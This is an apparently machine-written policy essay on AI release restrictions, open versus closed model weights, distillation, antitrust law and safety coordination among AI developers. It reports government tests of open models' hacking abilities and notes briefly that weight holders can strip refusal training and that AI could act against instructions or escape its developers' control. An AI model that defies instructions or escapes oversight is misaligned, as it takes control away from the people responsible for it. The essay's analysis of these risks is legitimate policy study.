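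Blocking requests causes a different problem, which continues after the release. A vaccine researcher or a company's security team may ask the same questions as an attacker and be refused too. Early access can also give selected partners an advantage over smaller competitors that have to wait.

The benefits depend partly on whether the restrictions work. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out, Fable could pose a comparable risk if users could easily get around its safeguards. Partners also gained time to strengthen their defences, which is a more dependable benefit because it remains even if someone gets around the safeguards.

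A small release can also teach a company more than internal tests. Suppose the company gives a model to a tenth of its customers for one period, which causes a tenth of the harm of a full release but reveals all the same flaws. In the example, the value to society rises to 2.04, compared with 0.9 for testing alone and −1.2 for a full release. The company would expect to earn 0.8, the same as from releasing to everyone at once.

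Those assumptions are generous to the small release, because carefully chosen partners won't behave like criminals, and a flaw that appears once in a million conversations may not show up among a few users. In the example, a small release would have to reveal more than 81% of unsafe models to beat internal testing. A developer could do both, using internal tests to catch obvious problems before anyone outside the company sees the model.

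In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that this had delayed some launches. The pause was separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, although some news reports confused the two.

Restrictions like these may harm the developer less than it fears. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for safety. Yet Fable came first on all the major benchmarks when it was released after the four-month wait, and for a short time no rival offered the public a better model, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares also rose on the November news. Neither fact shows what Anthropic would have earned by releasing sooner, and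 share prices move for many reasons. But both are easier to explain if a company that releases a few months late doesn't permanently lose most of its customers.

Even if a developer doesn't release a model to the public, someone could steal its weights, the model could act against instructions in a test, and staff could use it to build a more capable successor. A ban that covers only release might even speed up work on the successor, because the developer could do research on the chips it would otherwise have used to serve the new model to customers. Anthropic addressed part of this problem by also limiting its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Customers lose little from a limit on internal use if the model isn't yet on sale, although they may wait longer for the next one.

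## Do open weights help users more than they add to risk?

Anthropic could hold Mythos back for four months because it controlled the model's weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control. Any company can then sell access to the model, and customers with enough computing power can run it themselves.

### How open weights limit prices

In 2025 only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, a closed model. Sixteen hosts sold DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Competition between the hosts pushes the model's price towards the cost of running it.

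These hosts also limit what closed-model developers can charge. Suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens, and a customer thinks a closed model is worth $6 more because it makes fewer mistakes. The closed model's developer can charge that customer up to $7. If a better open model then appears at the same price and that $6 difference shrinks to $1, the developer can charge at most $2, so the customer saves money without ever using an open model.

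American developers faced this kind of pressure in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular ranking and cost far less than competing premium models.

### How much money is at stake?

Nagle and Yue studied sales on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on a science exam. Yet closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue.

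They then looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with better benchmark scores, and calculated that switching would have saved customers between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Their preferred estimate for the whole market, scaled up from the OpenRouter figure, is $24.8 billion, or about 70% of what customers spent. Other ways of scaling up give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

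The $24.8 billion is an estimate of savings that customers passed up. Nagle and Yue also estimated what open models had actually saved people, by calculating how much more their existing users would have paid for closed models, and got only $350 million to $1.23 billion. That leaves out any price cuts that closed-model developers made because of open rivals, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. The $24.8 billion probably overstates what customers lost. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and people who paid more may have received something that benchmarks don't measure.

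Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, attributes most of a 50-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level AI to open weights (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). The studies that separate the causes of the fall suggest that better technology mattered more than competition, although open models may also have helped good techniques spread.

The discount on open models varies widely. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in July that the median frontier open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

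### Why most of the money still goes to closed models

Open models have become much more popular since 2025. In mid-2026, Tunguz put their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69%. Mozilla puts them at about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. Its usage figure may be lower because it reflects earlier use, as the 100 trillion tokens Mozilla analysed are roughly what OpenRouter handled in 2025. Even if open models now process most of OpenRouter's tokens, their low prices mean they earn a much smaller share of revenue.

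Some customers pay more for closed models because those models are better at difficult work. Carey describes a test of long computer tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the improvements in leading closed models.

Other reasons have little to do with ability. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand and wariness of foreign models may matter, but their data can't separate these effects. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that businesses also find open models harder to deploy, support and govern. Hosts can take over some of this work. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle compared them to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system.

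If those obstacles shrink, closed-model developers could lose their most profitable customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

### What users gain besides lower prices

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can alter or discontinue its copy. Researchers also need the weights for some safety research, including part of AISI's work.

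Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

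All these benefits depend on developers continuing to give away expensive models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness, and found that the short-term benefits covered less than half the cost. Developers must therefore be counting on longer-term gains. If they stop expecting those gains, users will keep the open models they have but may not get new ones.

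### What a developer can no longer do

A developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban customers who misuse it, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. People who have the weights can also often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusion but also describes large benefits from open weights, especially for users with few resources.

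In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading open model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI tested only what people could get by changing their requests, so its results understate how easily someone with the weights could misuse the model.

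*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

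The network in this test had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions are more restricted, so the advantage a criminal would get from using a closed model instead of an open one is smaller than these scores suggest, and a criminal might even be able to do more with the open model.

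### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates measure the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index of hacking ability. The table also includes an earlier CAISI result from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

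| Source | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days on the same date |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available in early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
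| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag depends on the test and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the figure grew by a day each day after that. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, but Barry's figure for a newer model does not suggest that it is still shrinking. All these estimates compare public models, and developers may have had equally capable private models earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

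### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. An open release may add a lot of danger even if an equally capable closed model exists, because the closed model's safeguards block some misuse. It adds much less if people can already download an equally capable open model. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, when people could already download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, it probably added little risk, and it gave customers who distrust Chinese models another choice.

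The lag between a closed frontier model and an equally capable open one gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose that publishing a frontier model's weights on its first day would cause 100 units of harm, and that defenders who use closed models to find and repair weaknesses remove 10% of the remaining harm each month. Publishing an equally capable open model after six months would then cause 53 units of harm, compared with 73 after three months. A shorter lag brings cheap models to buyers sooner, but in this example cutting it from six months to three raises the harm by more than a third.

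Defenders can repair software in a few months, but making a population immune to a new pathogen takes longer. A lag before a capability reaches open-weight models may therefore only postpone harm from biological misuse.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of twelve releases raises the danger by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but together they raise the danger by 80%. AI companies use the same reasoning when they reserve the right to relax their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the risk after every release with the risk on one fixed date.

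### Could openness end the race?

Most safety arguments about open weights concern misuse by outsiders. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan instead examines the race between developers and finds that an extreme form of openness would end it.

He assumes that every company publishes its capability research immediately. The companies then share one frontier, which advances at a rate that depends on their average research share. A company that does more research therefore speeds up the next advance for its rivals as well as itself.

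1. The company can't get ahead, so research no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. With three companies, that chance stays at one in three whatever each of them does.

2. The company can't bring its own arrival forward by a month without doing the same for everyone. It therefore faces the whole increase in hazard from that month, V, where in a race it would face only V/N.

3. Its only gain is that it receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r. It stops speeding up once V reaches r, exactly as the companies would under a common rule.

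In the baseline, the cut in hazard that makes a company accept a month's delay therefore drops from 8.3% to 0.25%.

At the slower pace, customers would wait 69 months for the most capable AI instead of 18. They might wait even longer in practice, because Gan assumes that research costs a company nothing beyond its effect on the shared frontier. Real research is expensive, and each company would be tempted to let the others pay for it.

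Publishing weights after training is a much weaker kind of openness. Weights show rivals what a company has built, but not necessarily how it built it or what it is working on next. Real releases fall short of Gan's assumptions in several ways:

- They come late. In his baseline, a company that kept a three-month head start over two equal rivals would have a 38.5% chance of winning the prize instead of 33.3%, so it would still gain from speed.
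- Companies keep some research private, and work outside the shared frontier gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Only some companies publish. Developers of leading closed models can learn from open rivals and give little back.
- Publication also helps foreign companies, which Gan leaves out of his model.

His hazard also represents AI that escapes its developers' control, but not criminals' misuse of published work, so his result cannot show that openness is safe overall. The result does show that sharing findings could remove the reasons to race, but current open-weight releases share far less than it requires.

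Open weights could still weaken the race by making victory less profitable. If the prize in Gan's model shrinks from half to a quarter of what the companies stand to gain, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. A leader that expects cheap open rivals within months may not cut its tests short for such a brief advantage. But it might rush out new models because it can earn a good markup only while it is ahead. This is the escape-competition effect that Aghion and colleagues described. Nobody has measured which response is stronger among AI companies.

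### Copying the leader

Followers can catch up through distillation, by sending a stronger model many requests and training their own model on its answers. This costs much less than working everything out themselves. If a follower then publishes its weights, many hosts can sell abilities that another company paid to develop.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from these models in violation of the developers' terms. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object that these companies use it without permission and have made it the core of their strategy,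 which shortens development and lowers training costs.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress competition and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

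The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is fair than about whether it happens. Both have an interest in the answer, since the United States wants to protect its companies' lead and China wants its companies to catch up. Breaking a supplier's terms can be wrong even if the technique is common, but a breach doesn't establish how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying. Interconnects predicts that distillation will get harder because progress increasingly depends on the simulated tasks used to train models, and developers can hide those tasks more easily than their models' answers.

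If the copying is extensive, open models' low prices don't reflect the full cost of developing their abilities. In that case, Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, open models rely largely on work that closed-model companies paid for. Chinese state support may also keep prices down, though he stresses that outsiders can only guess how much.

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on a model that it can sell for a year. It earns $30 million a month above its running costs until a cheap copy appears, and $5 million a month afterwards. If the copy takes six months, the developer earns $210 million and recovers its investment. If the copy takes three months, it earns only $135 million and would have done better not to build the model. Buyers get a cheap version sooner, but they may wait longer for the next advance, a delay that someone who thinks AI is advancing too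 fast might welcome.

Distillation creates a separate safety problem, because a copy may have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. It also gives closed-model developers a commercial reason to keep their best models internal, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. Withholding them would slow copying, but more of the competition would then involve internal use that outsiders can't see.

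### Between open and closed

Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing.

| Choice | Price competition between hosts | Outside research | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | Yes | Anyone | No |
| Publish after a delay | Later | Partners first, then anyone | Only until publication |
| Publish only below an ability threshold | For less capable models | Anyone, for less capable models | Only the models it holds back |
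| Give approved researchers the weights | No | Approved researchers | Yes, unless a copy leaks |

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it judged the model to be so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it gave selected security partners access and strengthened the model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Z.ai's temporary one.

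Two weeks is enough to discover an obvious problem and cancel a release, but it gives defenders little time to prepare. In the example where defenders remove 10% of the remaining harm each month, two weeks would remove only about 5%. The work on safeguards also helps less than it would for a closed model, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. Delaying release until defenders had fixed the most serious weaknesses would protect people better, but customers would wait longer for cheap access.

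Sharing the weights only with approved researchers lets them study a model without exposing everyone else to misuse, if they keep the weights secure. But this doesn't lower prices or help a hospital that wants to run the model itself. A developer could restore some price competition by licensing the weights to several hosts, letting each set its own price and requiring them all to monitor use, though customers would still depend on the developer's permission.

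A capability threshold would let developers publish the weights of most models and hold back only those that could cause severe harm. Demirer and colleagues found that most demand is for models well below the highest ability available, so buyers might lose little. The threshold would also place the strictest limits on the first open model with a dangerous new ability, where marginal risk is highest.

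The main difficulty is that useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A strong programming model can also help find security flaws, so a strict limit on hacking ability could keep the best open models out of the market where customers spend the most. Testers would also need a safety margin, because people can make a model more capable by adapting it after release. AISI thinks its tests probably slightly understate what open models can do. The threshold could rise as defences improve, but lowering it later would not undo a release that came too early.

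## Can the law limit the race and keep price competition?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model, or tests it for two more months, loses less if its rivals do the same. Rivals that agree on this among themselves may break antitrust law, but they would be obeying the law if Congress ordered the same delay. The effect on buyers depends on which kind of competition the rule restricts.

### What competitors may not agree

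The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors per se, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did harm or had a good reason. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies may then show that it also benefited competition, for example by improving a product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

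An agreement to pause AI development looks a lot like a restriction of output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead applies competition law to a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause similar work. The legal risk depends on how the other developers come to pause.

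| Why the other developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They have signed a contract with each other | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Each has promised an auditor they all share that it will pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help them argue for the rule of reason |
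| A law requires it | None |

The federal government, the states and private customers can sue, and customers who win receive three times their loss. If an illegal six-month slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each, their loss would be $60 million and the companies would owe them $180 million.

### Can companies plead safety?

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, which would make buildings and bridges less safe.

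The Court didn't decide whether this was true. In its view, Congress had already chosen competition, so judges could not ask "whether competition is good or bad", and anyone who thought an industry was too dangerous for competition should take that argument to Congress.

AI companies that agreed to slow down would be in a similar position. Their agreement would concern research instead of fees, and the danger might be far greater, but the Court's reasoning would still apply. They would do better to argue that shared safety tests improve their products, because a court can count that as a benefit to competition. This argument works for a chatbot that misleads its users, but it is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, since most of the victims would not be customers. Harm to outsiders is the strongest reason to slow the race, but an antitrust court is poorly placed to consider it.

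### What competitors may do together

Developers still have considerable room to cooperate. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead suggests developers could go further by testing each other's unreleased models, sharing accident reports or pooling computing power for safety research.

They could also write common safety standards. Courts usually judge standard setting by the rule of reason, because buyers often benefit from it, but companies have also used safety standards to keep out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe in its model code. Plastic lost 394 to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit,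 from liability. Large AI developers could similarly write a standard that only they could afford to meet.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research extra protection. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the government pays only the actual loss if customers win, which would be $60 million in the example above. Congress gave standards organisations similar protection in 2004. The act would help developers that set up a joint safety laboratory. It probably wouldn't help them agree to slow down, because it does not cover most agreements that restrict the members' separate research.

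Companies that are unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Department of Justice to state, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable answer makes a government lawsuit unlikely, but customers can still sue.

European law is somewhat more permissive. Article 101(3) of the EU treaty permits an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999, the European Commission approved under this rule an agreement among makers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines to stop making the least efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to society from less pollution as well as the savings on electricity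 bills. AI developers could make a similar case for withholding untested models, but they would have to prove that their own customers gained enough from the delay.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 may test some of these rules. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely in public, when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and the heads of the other three agreed the same day. They argue that the deal makes their subscriptions less valuable because AI will improve more slowly than it would under competition.

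The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says he fears that AI could escape human control, and he doesn't want private agreements between profit-seeking companies to determine how safe it is.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. One likely defence is that they never made an agreement. Four executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The companies can also argue that they were petitioning the government, which antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together. Amodei had asked the government to mediate safety talks or at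 least "issue a narrow waiver" for the talks.

The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of the alleged deal, so they would need to prove that without the deal they would have had a better model or had it sooner. Altman's reply to Amodei may help them show there was a deal. He wrote that OpenAI could start giving people confidence in AI safety before Congress passed any law or antitrust exemption. A court could take this as a sign that the companies were already acting together, or as a statement about OpenAI's own plans.

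A public invitation to collude can be illegal even without an agreement. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. Only the commission can bring that kind of case, so the subscribers cannot sue on that basis. If they lose because the companies never made an agreement, the ruling won't establish whether an actual agreement to slow down would be legal.

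### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed one in an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). Representative Latta (2026) had offered almost the same text in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

Both versions would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They would also let companies coordinate on delaying or limiting the development, training or release of AI if they first gave the Attorney General written notice. Latta's version would also require notice to the Federal Trade Commission. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety.

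That burden of proof would discourage obvious abuse, but the text protects customers less well in other respects. The Attorney General could sue to stop a delay but would not have to approve it beforehand. The text sets no time limit, and the notices would be secret, so customers might not know that a delay existed. A clause ruling out price-fixing and boycotts applies to the exemption for sharing information but not to the one for coordinating delays. Companies could hardly prove that they had fixed prices only for safety, but the sponsors could easily extend the clause to cover both exemptions.

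The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which leaves it available for a later vote. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

Most of the antitrust experts that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Others doubted that Congress could write a rule to suit a fast-changing technology, whereas agencies can revise or withdraw guidance. One expert, citing the *Professional Engineers* decision, warned that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, companies would soon cite many other social goals too. At least one would accept an exemption, because coordination without clear limits might gradually spread. The Chamber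 chose these experts, so they don't represent the whole field, and knowing antitrust law doesn't make someone a good judge of how dangerous AI is.

Critics outside the panel doubt the companies' motives. In Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors.

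An exemption could help incumbents even if they never discussed prices. Suppose each leading developer spends $500 million on a new model every six months to avoid losing customers. If they all agree to release one model a year, each saves $500 million a year and keeps its customers. Buyers would wait longer for better models and lower prices. Smaller developers outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, so the leaders would gain most if regulation slowed those developers too. That helps explain why the head of the Federal Trade Commission is suspicious of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, as Godoy reported.

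But a slowdown that saves the companies money could also make a catastrophe less likely. An antitrust exemption would be easier to defend if it expired after a year or two, was open to any developer on the same terms, required companies to disclose delays and barred them from discussing prices. Companies that wanted only to coordinate on safety would have little reason to object to these conditions.

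### Audits without a speed limit

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by writing the safety rules itself. Regulators set safety rules for American airlines while leaving fares to competition. The closest thing the US has to shared rules for frontier AI is voluntary.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. As Gan explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

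The companies don't have to publish the audits, and the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise antitrust questions. Five days after the signing, Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", ABC News reported.

Gan's model cannot measure how well audits work, so he calculates what would happen if audits made all three companies spend more of their computing power on safety research. The table gives his results. The column for unchanged speed and the share left for customers follow from his formulas.

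| Safety research | Capability research | Left for customers | Chance of a catastrophe at unchanged speed | Chance of a catastrophe when racing companies respond | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance would fall to 46% if companies didn't feel safer and speed up in response, so their reaction cancels about a quarter of the benefit. That explains only a small part of the gap between racing and a common rule. Diminishing returns to safety research explain more of it, because five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast.

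Customers do badly in the bottom row, where research takes all the computing power. Real companies need revenue, which Gan leaves out, so they wouldn't let that happen. But if companies have to do more safety research while they keep racing, they may have fewer chips to serve customers, and prices could rise.

The audits could still be valuable. A cut of 21 percentage points would be very large if the true risk were near 75%, and auditors already working inside the companies could later check compliance with a speed limit. A bipartisan House bill of June 2026 would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Compulsory audits would make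 it harder for a company to abandon its promises, but in Gan's model the company would still have the same reasons to hurry.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm but doesn't set how fast it must work. As the liability formula showed, the right amount of liability can make a company choose the release date that would be best for society. This no longer works when the harm exceeds everything the company owns.

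Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and hurrying adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost other people $5 trillion. Hurrying then adds $5 billion to the expected harm, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss rises by only $500 million.

Trout proposes that the law require leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks. An insurer can inspect companies' work, pay for safety research, and charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because they may take less care when they won't bear the full cost of an accident. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or accepted safety measures that existed mainly on paper. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together. He would not let a company meet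 the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since it would then be insuring itself.

No insurer could cover a loss of $5 trillion. If the law required $50 billion of cover in the example, an accurate premium would rise by only $50 million when the developer hurried. That is a tenth of the $500 million the developer should already count, but executives can ignore a disaster they don't expect, whereas the developer would have to pay the premium this year. Inspections would probably do more good than the premium. An insurer that charged more for faster research would also be setting a mild speed limit. If the developers owned that insurer, Congress would need to make clear that antitrust law allowed it to charge more for speed.

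### Limits on speed

Only a shared rule on research speed directly addresses the race. Such a rule need not restrict price competition, but antitrust law makes it the hardest rule for companies to adopt on their own.

| Rule | Price competition | Release of new models | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards and audits | Continues, but fixed costs may drive out small developers | Delays or blocks models that fail | No limit |
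| Liability and insurance | Continues, with higher costs | Makes early release more expensive | Slows research only if premiums depend on speed |
| Common rule on research speed | Continues for existing models | Delays more capable models | Limits all developers that it covers |
| Agreement on price or output | Weakens or ends | No direct effect | No direct limit |

A speed limit could even help buyers of existing models. If a common rule in Gan's model delays the most capable AI by no more than a year, companies use 7.7% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, which leaves 87% for customers, up from 45%. Gan warns that this doesn't prove buyers would be better off, because his model has no prices and buyers would wait longer for better models. Companies might also respond by buying fewer chips.

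An agreement on prices could also slow the race, but only indirectly. Suppose higher prices tripled the value of the business that each company keeps whether or not it wins the prize. The prize would shrink from half to a quarter of what the companies stand to gain, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The common rule with a one-year limit would lower it to 47% without raising prices. If most of the extra revenue went to the winner, the race would speed up.

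Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that combines several of these rules. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

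The waiting period is the part most like a common rule. If a developer would otherwise build four much stronger models during Gan's 18-month takeoff period, four waits would add 8 to 12 months. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models. The government would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and check how companies use models that the public never sees.

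David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies steer the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic would have advantages under rules its chief executive helped design, since it can afford auditors and already has staff who write risk assessments.

But the waiting period would mostly restrict whichever developer has the best model, often Anthropic. If the law applied only to models well beyond those already available, a smaller developer that was catching up might never have to wait. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against paperwork that every developer must complete than against a limit on the leaders. Congress could adopt the waiting period without requirements that burden small developers.

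### Do compliance costs raise prices?

A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, doesn't depend on how much a company sells, so it doesn't directly affect the most profitable price. It can affect the price by driving a company out of the market. In the earlier Cournot example with a training cost of 3, the market supports four companies, which charge 2.80.

| Cost of audits per company | Companies that can cover their costs | Price | Consumer surplus |
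|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.80 | 25.9 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.80 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 22.8 |

At an audit cost of 0.5, customers lose 3.1, about twice what the three remaining companies spend on audits. A rule that raises the cost of every sale, such as a requirement to check each request for misuse, affects the price more immediately. With four companies, an extra cost of 0.5 per unit would raise the price by 0.40.

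Newcomers have the most trouble with fixed costs. A $20 million audit adds 4% to the cost of a $500 million model, but 40% to the cost of a $50 million model. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Most customers buy less capable ones, and the hosts that compete to serve existing open models would need no frontier audit. The government could also charge for audits in proportion to revenue, though a very capable model from a small company would still need a full audit.

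### Rivals abroad

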